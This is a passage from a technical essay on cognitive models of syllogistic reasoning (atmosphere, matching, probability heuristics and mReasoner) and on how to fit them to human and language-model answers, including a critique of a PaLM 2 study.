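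The choice between atmosphere and matching depends mostly on pairs with one E premise and one I or O premise, for which atmosphere predicts O and matching predicts E. By 1965 several studies had found more E conclusions than atmosphere allows, and *The effect of structure on syllogistic reasoning* (1965) set out to explain why. In the meta-analysis, 53% of the answers to EI1 were "no artists are chemists", as matching predicts, and at most 12% were in mood O. But for EI2 the most common answer was the valid Oca, at 37%, and for IE1 it was the valid Oac, at 44%. So matching does better than atmosphere on some of these pairs, but people seem to be reasoning correctly on others.

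This would make sense if different people used different methods, which is what Wetherick and Gilhooly found. They first re-examined the data Sells published in 1936 in support of atmosphere, and concluded that his procedure was unsatisfactory and that his results supported matching equally well. They then asked 71 people to draw conclusions from premises and to construct premises for given conclusions. Sixteen used logic and made few errors, 25 (about a third) gave answers in line with matching, and 30 seemed to be attempting logic but doing it badly. Gilhooly later described matching as one strategy among several.

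Illicit conversion has more direct support, because researchers can test it with a single premise. In one experiment that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird cite, about a third of the participants accepted the step from "all A are B" to "all B are A", and even more accepted the step from "some A are not B" to "some B are not A". But a third is far below what Revlis's claim that people always convert would predict. People may also convert less within a syllogism. When participants arranged cut-out shapes to represent the premises, they usually treated "all X are Y" as meaning that the two groups were the same, but this preference disappeared when the second premise was in mood O.

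Conversion also has trouble with the figural effect. If people freely reversed the premises, figure 1 should yield conclusions from c to a as readily as from a to c. In fact the answers to II1 were 61% "some artists are chemists" and almost never the converse. (Another 33% were NVC, the answer that conversion alone predicts.)

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird scored the theories on all 64 pairs. In each study, they counted an answer as reliable if it made up at least 16% of the responses to a pair, which is significantly more than the one in nine expected by chance. A theory scores a hit for each reliable answer it predicts, and a correct rejection for each unreliable answer it doesn't predict.

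| Theory | Hits | Correct rejections | All correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | 51% | 85% | 78% |
| Matching | 59% | 74% | 71% |
| Conversion | 44% | 93% | 83% |

Conversion came second of the seven theories, one point behind the leader. However, only about a fifth of the 576 combinations of premise pair and answer are reliable, so a theory that predicted no answers would score close to 80%. Conversion scored high largely because it predicts few answers, and it missed more than half of the reliable ones.

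The questionable entries in the list of predictions also affect these scores. When I apply the 16% criterion to the pooled percentages, the totals are 78% for atmosphere, 70% for matching and 84% for conversion, close to the published ones. With the predictions in the ten-row table above, matching rises to about 77% and conversion to about 85%, with conversion's hits rising from 47% to 56%. Most of the apparent gap between matching and atmosphere therefore depends on how one interprets the tie between I and O.

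### From a set of answers to probabilities

A rule that names two acceptable answers doesn't yet predict a response distribution. It also has to give the other seven answers some probability, because otherwise a single unexpected answer would rule the theory out. Modelers usually do this by assuming that the reasoner sometimes doesn't follow the rule.

Let *g* be the probability of guessing at random among the nine options, and *v* the probability of answering NVC regardless of the premises. The rest of the time the reasoner follows the rule and chooses evenly among the *k* answers that it allows. Then

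P(answer) = (1 − *g* − *v*) × *r* + *v* × *n* + *g*/9,

where *r* is 1/*k* if the rule allows the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and *n* is 1 for NVC and 0 for anything else.

Suppose *g* is 0.18 and *v* is 0.20. For EI1, atmosphere then gives

- Oac and Oca: 0.62/2 + 0.02 = 33% each
- NVC: 0.20 + 0.02 = 22%
- each of the other six answers: 2%.

Matching gives the same percentages as atmosphere, but to Eac and Eca instead of Oac and Oca. For II1, atmosphere gives Iac and Ica 33% each, while conversion gives NVC 84% and each of the other responses 2%. NVC gets 84% because the conversion rule and the NVC rate both lead to it.

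For atmosphere, which always allows exactly two answers, the best values of *g* and *v* can be calculated by hand. Let *M* be the share of all answers that are neither NVC nor allowed by the rule, and *N* the share that are NVC. Guesses account for all of *M*, and they fall on those six options two thirds of the time. The maximum-likelihood estimates are therefore

*g* = 3*M*/2 and *v* = *N* − *M*/6,

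provided that neither *v* nor 1 − *g* − *v* comes out negative. If 12% of a language model's answers miss and 22% are NVC, this gives the 0.18 and 0.20 of the example. When a theory allows different numbers of answers for different pairs, a numerical search has to take the place of these formulas.

With shuffled options, *g* also includes any position bias in a language model, and the recorded option order can show how much.

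A single NVC rate is also crude. People answered NVC to 76% of EE3 problems and to 4% of AI2 problems, and no constant can match both. Using one rate for valid pairs and another for invalid ones would fit much better, but a reasoner who looks only at moods can't tell which pairs are valid, so the second rate would add the logical ability that the theory is supposed to do without. A separate rate for each row of the ten-row table avoids this problem, because moods alone determine the row, but it requires up to nine more parameters.

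Errors needn't be uniform either. In Revlis's model of atmosphere, people can make mistakes when they combine the features. If each feature is independently wrong with probability *e*, then EI1 yields O with probability (1 − *e*)², E and I with probability *e*(1 − *e*) each, and A with probability *e*². With *e* at 0.1, these are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. This version can explain why some wrong moods are more common than others, but not the human answers to EI1, because it makes E and I equally likely and people strongly preferred E to I.

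The even split between the two term orders is a further assumption, and it is plainly wrong for people in figures 1 and 2. The probability heuristics model starts from a similar rule for choosing the mood, but it also has rules for the term order and for when to answer NVC.

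## The probability heuristics model

Atmosphere and matching describe how people pick a mood without explaining why anyone would reason that way. The probability heuristics model (PHM) has similar rules, but it justifies them with probability theory. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *The Probability Heuristics Model of Syllogistic Reasoning*, argue that people treat syllogisms like everyday inferences, where little is certain, so some of the answers that logic counts as errors are reasonable guesses. (Their paper uses the Scholastic numbering of the figures.)

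### Quantifiers as probabilities

In PHM, a quantified statement restricts P(b|a), the probability that something is b given that it is a. Δ is a small number, and the last column gives each statement's informativeness, explained below.

| Statement | Probability that an a is b | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| All a are b (A) | exactly 1 | 4.99 bits |
| Most a are b | at least 1 − Δ, but below 1 | 4.35 bits |
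| Few a are b | above 0, but at most Δ | 3.00 bits |
| Some a are b (I) | above 0 | 1.83 bits |
| No a are b (E) | exactly 0 | 0.48 bits |
| Some a are not b (O) | below 1 | 0.05 bits |

A conclusion is probabilistically valid, or p-valid, if the premises guarantee that the probability linking the end terms falls within the conclusion's range, whatever values the other probabilities take. The calculation assumes that the end terms are connected only through the middle term, so that among bakers, for example, being an artist does not change the chance of being a chemist.

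Take EI1, "no artists are bakers; some bakers are chemists". Some of the chemists are bakers, and none of those is an artist, so

P(artist | chemist) ≤ 1 − P(baker | chemist) < 1.

This is the condition for "some chemists are not artists" (Oca). In the other direction, P(chemist | artist) could be anything from 0 to 1, because all we know about the artists is that they don't bake. So Oca is the only p-valid conclusion, as it is in logic.

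For II1, "some artists are bakers; some bakers are chemists", the conclusion "some artists are chemists" is p-valid although it isn't logically valid. If 10% of bakers are artists and 20% are chemists, independence implies that 2% of bakers are both, and the overlap is above zero whatever the percentages. On this view, the 61% of people who drew that conclusion in the meta-analysis were right. But its p-validity depends entirely on the independence assumption, which nothing in the premises supports. In total, 31 of the 64 premise pairs have a p-valid conclusion: the 22 that have a logically valid conclusion even if terms may be empty, plus nine others, including all four II pairs.

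### Which statements are informative

PHM's rules depend on how surprising each type of statement would be if it were true. Chater and Oaksford measure this with Shannon's formula, in which a statement *s* that is true with probability P(*s*) carries log₂(1/P(*s*)) bits of information.

They then assume that most words apply to only a small share of things, an assumption they call rarity. Two categories picked at random, such as toupees and tables, usually don't overlap, so "no toupees are tables" is true but uninformative.

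The order of the four standard moods follows from this. Let *p* be the probability that two random categories don't overlap at all, and *q* the probability that the first lies entirely inside the second. Then E is true with probability *p*, I with 1 − *p*, A with *q* and O with 1 − *q*. Rarity means that *p* is above one half, so I is true less often than E. Complete inclusion is only one kind of overlap, so *q* is smaller than 1 − *p*. Therefore

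*q* < 1 − *p* < *p* < 1 − *q*,

and the order from most to least informative is A, I, E, O. Without rarity, E could be more informative than I, and PHM would make a different prediction for EI1.

The bit values in the table come from a simple geometric model that treats categories as circles placed at random on a plane, with the predicate's circle twice as wide as the subject's. They correspond to A being true 3% of the time, I 28%, E 72% and O 97%. O carries far less information than the others because it is false only when A is true, which is rare.

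### The five heuristics

Three heuristics produce a conclusion, and two determine how readily people give it.

The **min-heuristic** gives the conclusion the mood of the less informative premise, called the min-premise. In AI2 ("all bakers are artists; some chemists are bakers"), the min-premise is the second one, so the conclusion is in mood I. The heuristic gives the mood of the p-valid conclusion for 22 of the 31 p-valid pairs. Eight of the nine exceptions are the EI and IE pairs, where the min mood is E but only an O conclusion is p-valid, so the heuristic's answer is wrong even by PHM's own standard.

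The **p-entailment heuristic** gives a second answer that the first makes probable. A leads to I, E leads to O, and I and O lead to each other. If a reasoner's first answer is "some chemists are artists", the second is "some chemists are not artists".

The **attachment heuristic** determines the subject of the conclusion. If the subject of the min-premise is an end term, it becomes the subject of the conclusion. In AI2 this gives "some chemists are artists", which 71% of answers in the meta-analysis matched. Otherwise, the end term of the more informative premise, the max-premise, becomes the subject. An O conclusion starts with "some", so if a premise also starts with "some", the conclusion attaches to that premise rather than to an E premise. The second answer can therefore have its terms in the opposite order from the first.

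Under the **max-heuristic**, people are more confident in a conclusion when the max-premise is more informative, and they answer NVC when their confidence is low. For example, AO and EO pairs both lead to an O conclusion, but A is far more informative than E. In the data that Chater and Oaksford pooled, O conclusions made up 66% of the answers to the four AO pairs and 19% of the answers to the four EO pairs.

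Finally, the **O-heuristic** is to avoid O conclusions because they are so uninformative. In the same data, people found the right mood 86% of the time when the valid conclusion was in mood A, I or E, and 47% of the time when it was in mood O.

For EI1, the steps are:

1. E is less informative than I, so the conclusion is in mood E.
2. The E premise has artists as its subject, so the first answer is "no artists are chemists" (Eac).
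3. The p-entailment of E is O.
4. O attaches to "some bakers are chemists". The subject of that premise is the middle term, so the premise's end term, chemists, becomes the subject. The second answer is "some chemists are not artists" (Oca).
5. The max-premise is in mood I, so confidence is moderate and NVC is common. The O-heuristic makes Oca rarer still.

The valid answer is therefore PHM's second choice. Implementations of the model should use the full attachment rule. The paper also offers a simpler version, which copies the term order of the premise most similar to the conclusion, but for EI1 this version gives Oac instead. That answer contradicts the paper's list of pairs whose two answers have opposite term orders, which includes EI1.

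### Fit to human answers

Chater and Oaksford tested PHM on five experiments. They first ignored term order and used six parameters, each an average taken from the data. Four are the percentages of min answers for each type of max-premise (70% for A, 31% for I, 19% for E and 18% for O). The fifth is the percentage of p-entailment answers (11%), and the sixth is the percentage for each mood that PHM doesn't predict (1.2%). The model assigns the remaining percentage to NVC. The correlation between predicted and observed percentages was 0.90, both overall and on the invalid pairs alone, so the fit doesn't depend on people getting the valid pairs right.

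Including term order requires a seventh parameter, for E and I conclusions with their terms reversed. With this parameter, the correlation over the 512 percentages for the eight conclusions was 0.86. This is a good result for so few parameters, but the correlation was calculated on the same data used to fit them.

Averages can also hide large errors on individual pairs. For EI1, the six-parameter version predicts 31% E, 11% O and 56% NVC, while the pooled data have 32%, 27% and 37%. Some of this discrepancy may come from the data, because two of the experiments, with 98 of the 158 participants, offered only conclusions from c to a. Participants in those experiments could choose the valid Oca but not the tempting Eac. In Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's data, where people wrote their own conclusions, 53% of the answers to EI1 were Eac.

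People also seem to notice validity in a way the heuristics don't explain. When one premise was in mood A, they gave the min answer 79% of the time if it was logically valid and 60% if it wasn't. Chater and Oaksford accept that some people may check their conclusions, but leave checking out of the model.

### "Most" and "few"

PHM applies to "most" and "few" without modification, whereas atmosphere, matching and conversion have no rules for them. PHM predicts that "most artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists" will lead to "most artists are chemists", because "most" is less informative than "all". Adding the two quantifiers increases the number of premise pairs from 64 to 144.

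Chater and Oaksford ran two experiments, each with 20 people and 64 premise pairs. Participants could tick more than one conclusion, and all the conclusions ran from c to a. With "all", "most", "few" and "some are not", PHM's predictions, using four parameters, had a correlation of 0.94 with the responses. With "most", "few", "some" and "no", the correlation fell to 0.65, so PHM explained only 42% of the variance. Chater and Oaksford attribute the drop to the second set of quantifiers being closer in informativeness, which makes the min-premise harder to identify.

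After two O premises, 69% of participants in the first experiment accepted an O conclusion, compared with 18% in the older data. Chater and Oaksford call this puzzling for every current theory. Answers to premise pairs with "few" suggested that people found the word less informative than the model assumes.

Oaksford, Roberts and Chater (2002), in *Relative informativeness of quantifiers used in syllogistic reasoning*, attribute the second problem to an ambiguity in "few", which can mean "few, if any", allowing for none, or "a few", allowing for all. They gave students descriptions such as a room with 50 artists, of whom 15 are beekeepers, and asked which quantifiers applied. From the answers of 81 students they calculated 6.09 bits for "all", 4.18 for "most", 2.60 for "some", 0.96 for "no" and 0.63 for "some are not". "Few" came to 0.65 bits on the first reading, about the same as "some are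 not", and 2.61 on the second, about the same as "some".

This is evidence for the ambiguity, but it doesn't show that participants in 1999 used one reading in the first experiment and the other in the second, as the explanation requires. It also isn't an independent test of rarity, because the calculation still assumes that most categories don't overlap.

### The objection from mental models

According to mental-model theory, PHM's main rival, people imagine situations in which the premises are true and may look for counterexamples to their conclusions. By comparison, PHM can look like a set of tricks for one laboratory task, with no account of how people understand the premises. Philip Johnson-Laird and his colleagues have also applied mental models to arguments with several quantifiers, with premises such as "no Princeton letter is in the same place as any Cambridge letter". PHM has no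 general way to measure how informative such statements are, and Chater and Oaksford concede that the evidence on these arguments favours mental models.

They reply that people have to understand the premises to know which is less informative, so in proposing PHM they deny only that people go on to perform complex derivations. They also argue that looking for counterexamples is useless with "most" and "few". An artist who isn't a baker doesn't refute "most artists are bakers", so finding one reveals little about whether the conclusion is reasonable.

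The two theories are partly compatible, because Chater and Oaksford suggest that people who check their conclusions may use mental models to do so. The theories therefore differ on how often people check, and the gap between 79% and 60% suggests that some people do.

Another objection is that PHM covers too few quantifiers. Pereira-Fariña (2014), in *Some Reflections on the Set-based and the Conditional-based Interpretations of Statements*, points out that the model leaves out expressions such as "all but three" and "twenty-five". According to him, Oaksford and Chater reply that people rarely use these in daily life and can convert them to proportions if they know the size of the group.

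### Fitting the model to a language model

The parameters that Chater and Oaksford used for people can cause trouble with a language model that rarely answers NVC. If the min answer gets 95% and the p-entailment 11%, the total is already above 100%. A safer version first sets the probability of giving any conclusion at all, then divides it among the eight conclusions. It also has seven parameters:

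- *c*, the probability of giving a conclusion, with a separate value for each mood of the max-premise
- *e*, the share of conclusions that match the second answer
- *o*, the share that match the predicted E or I conclusion with its terms reversed (every pair has exactly one such conclusion)
- *g*, the share spread evenly over the other five conclusions.

The first answer gets the remaining share, 1 − *e* − *o* − *g*. Suppose *c* is 0.9 for I max-premises, *e* is 0.2, and *o* and *g* are 0.1 each. Then, for EI1, Eac gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, Oca gets 18%, Eca gets 9%, NVC gets 10%, and the other five answers get 1.8% each.

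These parameters don't need a numerical search. Each *c* is the share of answers other than NVC for pairs with the corresponding max-premise. The max-premise is A in 28 pairs, I in 20, E in 12 and O in only four, so the estimate for O will be the least certain. The other three parameters can be estimated from the 48 pairs whose premises differ in mood. For some of the remaining 16, attachment doesn't determine the order of the terms in the conclusion, and Chater and Oaksford split the predicted share equally between the two orders.

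The max-heuristic predicts that *c* is highest for A, lower for I and lowest for E and O. The fit can put the four values of *c* in any order, so a good fit doesn't by itself support the heuristic. If a model almost never answers NVC, like the LLaMA-3 8B that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested without instruction training, every *c* will be close to 1 and the data can't test the heuristic.

Estimating *e* requires repeated samples, because counting only top answers can hide the second answer. Separate validity judgments need different treatment, because accepting one conclusion doesn't exclude another. Chater and Oaksford re-analysed an experiment of this kind in which people accepted p-entailments nearly as often as min conclusions (25% and 30%).

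The probability heuristics model also needs to be fitted separately to each language model's responses. *Do Models Capture Individuals?* (Riesterer, Brand and Ragni, 2020) describes the focus on pooled data as a major reason cognitive models of syllogistic reasoning perform poorly, and pooling responses from several language models would cause the same problem.

Syllogisms with "most" and "few" make a good test on new material, because a language model can't answer them by recalling the valid forms from a logic textbook. The two quantifiers add 80 premise pairs, each with twelve possible conclusions plus NVC. A sensible procedure is to estimate the parameters on the 64 standard pairs and keep them fixed for the new ones. The values of *c* for "most" and "few" should then fall between those for A and I. Before it is given any of the new syllogisms, the language model can also judge the room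 descriptions that Oaksford and colleagues used, to test whether it orders the quantifiers as people do.

The 24 new pairs that combine "few" with an I, E or O premise are best analysed separately, since the prediction depends on how the model interprets "few". For the other 56, the test should be whether the min answer is the most common conclusion. Matching exact percentages is too strict a test, because people's own answers to the OO pairs changed considerably when the other quantifiers in the experiment changed. Comparing the model's answers with the human ones would also require the 1999 format, which offered four conclusions and allowed more than one to be ticked. The published paper includes the human results, so they may be in a model's training data.

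## Mental-model theory and the mReasoner program

According to mental-model theory, people imagine a few individuals who make the premises true and draw a conclusion from that scene. Some people then look for a counterexample, which is a different scene in which the premises are still true but the conclusion is false. The theory attributes much of the difference between good and poor reasoners to this search. In the probability heuristics model, by contrast, people accept or reject a conclusion according to how informative the statements are, without searching for counterexamples. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2021), in *Reasoning About Properties*, describe mReasoner, a computer program that implements mental-model theory. The program makes random choices, so running it many times on the same premise pair produces a response distribution.

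### One run of the program

Take II1, "some artists are bakers; some bakers are chemists". The program goes through up to five steps:

1. It translates each premise into a constraint on numbers. For "some artists are bakers", at least one artist has to be a baker.
2. It draws a number at random and builds that many individuals. Suppose it builds three: an artist who is also a baker and a chemist, an artist who is a baker, and an artist.
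3. It forms a conclusion with two rules. The first gives the conclusion the mood that atmosphere theory predicts. The second sets the term order: from a to c in figure 1, from c to a in figure 2, and at random in figures 3 and 4. The result is "some artists are chemists", which is true of the first individual.
4. It may then search for a counterexample. Here it can split the first individual into an artist who is a baker and a baker who is a chemist.
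5. Both premises are still true, but no artist is a chemist any more. The program has no weaker conclusion to try, so it answers NVC.

| First model | After the split |
|---|---|
| artist, baker, chemist | artist, baker |
| artist, baker | artist, baker |
| artist | artist |
| | baker, chemist |

Steps 1 to 3 make up the program's fast, intuitive part (system 1), and steps 4 and 5 make up its deliberate part (system 2). If the program skips the search, it answers "some artists are chemists". The same procedure can therefore produce both common human answers to II1, which were "some artists are chemists" (61%) and NVC (33%) in the meta-analysis.

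What mReasoner adds to atmosphere is the term order, the requirement that the conclusion be true in the model, and the search.

The program can revise a model by splitting an individual, adding one, or moving a property from one individual to another. For AA4, "all bakers are artists; all bakers are chemists", the first conclusion may be "all artists are chemists", which the program can refute by adding an artist who is neither a baker nor a chemist. For EE1, "no artists are bakers; no bakers are chemists", the first conclusion is "no artists are chemists", which the program can refute by moving a property so that one of the artists is a chemist. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird took the three operations from an experiment in which people represented premises with cut-out shapes.

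### The four parameters

Four numbers control the random choices. Their names differ between papers:

| Symbol | Name in Khemlani and Johnson-Laird | Name in Eisape and colleagues | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | size | LEN | The average number of individuals in the first model |
| ε | atypicality | BROAD | The probability of drawing on every kind of individual the premises allow, instead of only the typical ones |
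| σ | search | SYSTM2 | The probability of searching for a counterexample |
| ω | reconclude | WEAKEN | The probability of trying a weaker conclusion after finding a counterexample, instead of answering NVC |

For "some artists are bakers", the typical individuals are artists who are bakers and artists who may or may not be bakers. The full set also includes bakers who aren't artists.

Weakening means going from "all" to "some", or from "no" to "some are not". It matters for AA4, where "all artists are chemists" is wrong but "some artists are chemists" is valid. Let *f* be the chance that a search finds an existing counterexample, and assume that the first model supports the first conclusion. Then the approximate probabilities are

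| Pair | First conclusion | Weaker conclusion | NVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| II1 | 1 − σ*f* | none available | σ*f* |
| AA4 | 1 − σ*f* | σ*f*ω | σ*f*(1 − ω) |

Answers to II1 therefore depend on σ but not on ω. For AA4, ω determines whether a successful search leads to the valid answer or to a mistaken NVC.

### Fit to human answers

To fit the meta-analysis, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird ran the program 100 times on each premise pair at 1,512 parameter settings and kept the setting that fit best. That setting had an average model size of 3.0, an atypicality of 0.4, a search probability of 0.6 and a weakening probability of 1. They then ran it 1,000 times per pair. The correlation with the 576 human percentages (64 pairs with nine options each) was 0.80, and the root-mean-square error was 13 percentage points, which is larger than the average percentage of 11.

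Under the 16% criterion used to rank the older theories, mReasoner gets 89% of its predictions right, compared with 78% for the previous version of mental-model theory. But the program's four parameters were estimated from the same answers it then predicted. Anthony (2026) makes this point about the 0.80 in *AI Mental Models*, when comparing that figure with the score of a small neural network inspired by mReasoner.

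The program also answers NVC too often, as Khemlani and Johnson-Laird acknowledge. On II1, for example, a σ of 0.6 would make 60% of the answers NVC if every search succeeded, which is nearly twice the human figure.

Some evidence supports the division into two stages. People answered correctly 67% of the time when the program's first conclusion was valid, and 17% when it wasn't. But a reasoner who combined atmosphere with a figural rule would reach much the same first conclusions, so this result does little to show whether people build models to reach them.

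A more direct test is to look at the models people build. Todorovikj, Brand and Ragni (2023) found in *Preferred Mental Models in Syllogistic Reasoning* that people could construct correct models fairly easily and that most syllogisms had a preferred model. But these preferred models had no relation to the conclusions people drew, and the two should be related if people read their conclusions off their models. The theory's defenders could reply that a model built on request may differ from the one people use when reasoning.

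The program also did badly on a task other than the one it fits best. In *Necessity, Possibility and Likelihood in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Brand, Todorovikj and Ragni (2024) asked 50 people to select every conclusion that was possible given the premises. They combined the results with earlier answers from 100 people who had selected every conclusion that necessarily followed. When people in the group of 100 chose an "all" conclusion, they also chose a "some" conclusion only 23% of the time, while mReasoner did so 92% of the time. Many people take "some" to mean "some but not all", but the program doesn't. An experiment that allows one answer per problem can't show this difference, so the 0.80 could still be accurate. It would matter for language-model data with several answers per problem, such as the separate validity judgments.

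### PaLM 2 among simulated reasoners

Eisape and colleagues used mReasoner to interpret the answers that PaLM 2 generated. They mapped the ways in which mReasoner can answer and located the language models on that map, rather than looking for the parameter values that best matched each language model.

Eisape and colleagues chose six values for each parameter, with average model sizes from 2.0 to 4.5 and probabilities from 0 to 0.9. This gives 6⁴ = 1,296 settings. Of these, 923 answered every premise pair 100 times within the 60-second limit. The researchers report that these 923 were spread fairly evenly over the grid and that the limit did not disproportionately remove the most deliberative settings, which should be the slowest because they use large models and repeated searches.

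They then described each setting by its answers to the 27 valid pairs. With eight possible conclusions for each pair, this gives a list of 27 × 8 = 216 probabilities, or a point in a 216-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the 923 points differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A point's score on the first component is

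*z*₁ = (*x* − *m*) · *w*₁,

where *x* is its list of probabilities, *m* is the average list for the 923 settings, and *w*₁ is the direction of the component.

The first component accounted for 77% of the variance. Scores on it rose mainly with the search probability σ and less strongly with the weakening probability ω, so Eisape and colleagues call it deliberative reasoning. The second component mostly reflected ε. Among the four sizes of PaLM 2, larger models scored higher on the first component, and Eisape and colleagues concluded that language models reason more deliberatively as they get bigger.

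Larger models might score higher on the first component simply because they have learned more of the right answers. In mReasoner, searching and weakening often lead to the valid answer, so the component also correlated strongly with accuracy. To control for this, Eisape and colleagues set the probability of every correct answer to zero, rescaled the remaining probabilities, and repeated the analysis on the errors alone. Larger PaLM 2 models still scored higher on the new first component, which had a correlation of 0.6 with σ and less than 0.15 with each of the other parameters.

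They repeated both analyses with three sizes of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. Larger models again scored higher when all answers were included, but the relation between size and score was not significant when the correct answers were removed.

### Problems with the inference

Every list of 216 probabilities gets a score on the first component, including one from a program that guesses at random. The score gives a position along one direction and leaves out how far the point lies from anything mReasoner can produce. The share of a language model's deviation from the average that the first *k* components capture is

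(*z*₁² + … + *zₖ*²) / |*x* − *m*|².

Suppose the squared distance |*x* − *m*|² is 10 and the scores on the first two components are 1 and 0.5. The two components capture 1.25/10 = 12.5% of the deviation, and the map doesn't show the other 87.5%. Eisape and colleagues report neither this share nor the distance from the map for any language model. Even a small distance from the map wouldn't establish a match with mReasoner, because a point can lie on the map in an area where no parameter setting falls. The distance to the nearest of the 923 settings would reveal this.

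Llama 2's trouble with IA1, "some artists are bakers; all bakers are chemists", is a reason to expect large distances. People find this pair easy. mReasoner first concludes "some artists are chemists", which is valid, so no search can refute it and the pair should be easy at any setting. Llama 2's errors on it must have some other source, but they still contribute to its score.

A bigger problem is that Eisape and colleagues left out the 37 premise pairs for which NVC is correct, because the language models almost never gave that answer. A counterexample search should have its clearest effect on these pairs. On II1, for example, a reasoner with σ near 1 should usually answer NVC, whatever ω is. PaLM 2's accuracy on the 37 pairs was close to 0% at every size, which is how mReasoner behaves when it rarely searches. The conclusion that larger models deliberate more therefore conflicts with their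 answers to more than half of the problems.

The conflict might come from how the researchers collected the answers, since the short outputs and exact string match may have hidden some NVC answers. In that case the 37 pairs wouldn't be evidence for or against deliberation. The validity judgments, which did produce NVC, would be better data for this test.

NVC is also missing as an answer to the 27 valid pairs, because the list has only eight entries for each. A search can end in a weaker conclusion or in NVC, but the analysis includes only the weaker conclusions. As a result, the first component may partly measure a preference for "some" and "some are not" over "all" and "no". A language model with this preference for an unrelated reason, such as a tendency to avoid sweeping statements, could score as more deliberative. Comparing models with similar overall shares of "some" conclusions would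 help separate the two explanations.

Removing the correct answers makes the data noisier, especially for the most accurate models. If a model answers a premise pair correctly 28 times out of 30, the two errors become its entire distribution for that pair, and if it is correct all 30 times, there are no responses left to rescale. The correlation of 0.6 is also modest, since σ accounts for about 36% of the variation in scores among the simulated reasoners. A difference in score could easily come from something else.

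Finally, the trends are based on very few language models. Four models would line up in order of size by chance once in 24 times, and three models once in six. The Llama 2 result is also weak evidence, because three points almost never produce a significant correlation. It does not replicate the PaLM 2 finding, but it does not show that the two families differ.

Eisape and colleagues state that their interpretation assumes language models follow the same heuristic strategies as people. They leave comparisons with other theories to future work. Without this assumption, the result is that larger PaLM 2 models give answers that resemble, along one dimension, those mReasoner gives when it searches more.

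### Estimating the parameters directly

Researchers can instead fit mReasoner to each language model, as Khemlani and Johnson-Laird fitted it to people. They compare the language model's answers to all 64 premise pairs, with all nine response options, against mReasoner's simulated answers at every parameter setting, and keep the closest setting. They can then use the measure of fit to identify language models that mReasoner can't describe. The simulations don't depend on the data, so researchers can run them once and reuse them for every language model. Running each of the 64 pairs 100 times at each of the 1,512 settings produces about 9.7 million simulated answers.

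A good fit doesn't guarantee reliable parameter values, though. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2016), in *How people differ in syllogistic reasoning*, fitted the program to each of 20 students from a 1978 experiment, and they repeated the exercise in the 2021 paper with the same answers and the same grid. The average correlation was 0.70 both times, but many of the estimates changed:

| Parameter | Students with the same estimate both times | Largest change |
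|---|---|---|
| λ (size) | 7 of 20 | 2.0 |
| ε (atypicality) | 6 of 20 | 0.6 |
| σ (search) | 15 of 20 | 0.2 |
| ω (weakening) | 6 of 20 | 0.6 |

Only the search probability was stable. Chance alone would produce about seven matches for it, given how often each value occurs. Some of the changes in the other three parameters may come from revisions to the program or from its randomness. But the changes left the fit almost the same, so these three parameters can't be determined very precisely from the answers.

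This affects the explanations researchers draw from a fit. Both papers divided the students into three groups. In 2016, the best reasoners appeared to build small models of typical individuals (λ = 2.0, ε = 0) and always search for counterexamples, with a correlation of 0.90. In 2021, the best group appeared to build large models (λ = 4.5, ε = 0.4) and search for counterexamples 80% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.92. The 2021 paper cites the larger models as one reason for the group's accuracy, but the 2016 estimates contradict this explanation.

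Riesterer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fitted mReasoner to each of the 139 people in the online experiment, using a finer grid of 14,641 settings. The estimates of σ and ω clustered at high and low values, which would separate people who deliberate from people who don't. The estimates of λ and ε were spread evenly over their ranges. This could reflect real differences between people, but it could also happen if the answers hardly constrained these parameters. Fitting each person separately raised the median share of correctly predicted answers by six percentage points, but mReasoner still did no better than a baseline that always predicts the most common human answer to each pair. The probability heuristics model did slightly better than this baseline.

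For a language model, it therefore makes sense to report every setting that fits nearly as well as the best one, and to repeat the search on bootstrap samples of the word triples. If σ stays within a narrow range across these fits, researchers can use it to compare models of different sizes even when they can't use λ, ε and ω. With PaLM 2's generated answers, the near-absence of NVC would probably push σ towards zero at every size. Its validity judgments might give a higher value, and the difference would show how much the model's apparent deliberation depends on how the researchers asked the question.

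## Scoring and comparing the fits

The theories make the same predictions for many of the 64 premise pairs, so a theory can fit a language model's answers well even when another theory describes them better. A fair comparison depends on the premise pairs where their predictions differ and on scores that don't reward vague predictions. It also requires knowing how well one could score with a wrong theory or with no theory.

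### Premise pairs that separate the theories

The table shows the mood of the conclusion that each theory predicts, ignoring term order. PHM is the probability heuristics model.

| Moods of the premises | Pairs | Atmosphere | Matching | PHM, first answer | PHM, second answer | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and I | 8 | O | E | E | O | O |
| E and O | 8 | O | E | O | I | NVC |
| I and O | 8 | O | I or O | O | I | NVC |
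| E and E | 4 | E | E | E | O | NVC |
| I and I | 4 | I | I | I | O | NVC |
| O and O | 4 | O | O | O | I | NVC |
| A and any mood | 28 | same mood | same mood | same mood | varies | same mood |

Atmosphere and matching contradict each other on only 16 of the 64 premise pairs, those that join an E premise with an I or O premise. PHM's first answer contradicts atmosphere only on the eight pairs that join E with I, where it agrees with matching. It contradicts matching only on the eight that join E with O, where it agrees with atmosphere.

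Suppose a language model always gave a conclusion in the atmosphere mood. Matching would predict the right mood on 48 of the 64 pairs, a score of 75%, even though the model never used matching. PHM's first answer would score 88%. An average over all 64 pairs hides most of the difference between the theories, so researchers should also report the score on the pairs where the theories' predictions differ.

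The count of 16 depends on how one interprets matching. *Improving Cognitive Models for Syllogistic Reasoning* (Bischofberger and Ragni, 2020) took matching's predictions from Wetherick and Gilhooly's original paper, where E, I and O tie and only A ranks lower. Matching then allows either E or O when the premises are E and O, so it no longer contradicts atmosphere on those pairs. The two theories contradict each other only on the eight pairs with an E and an I premise.

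PHM's second answer also makes the theories harder to tell apart. For an E and an I premise, PHM's two answers include both the mood that atmosphere predicts and the mood that matching predicts, so only the term order or the share of each answer can count against PHM. The mood of mReasoner's first conclusions doesn't distinguish mReasoner from the other theories either. In Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's 2021 account, these conclusions take the atmosphere mood, while in Bischofberger and Ragni's version, their mood follows an order of quantifiers like PHM's. The evidence for mReasoner therefore has to come from its NVC answers, weakened conclusions and term orders.

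### One premise pair scored in several ways

Suppose a language model answers EI1 ("no artists are bakers; some bakers are chemists") 100 times, with these invented results:

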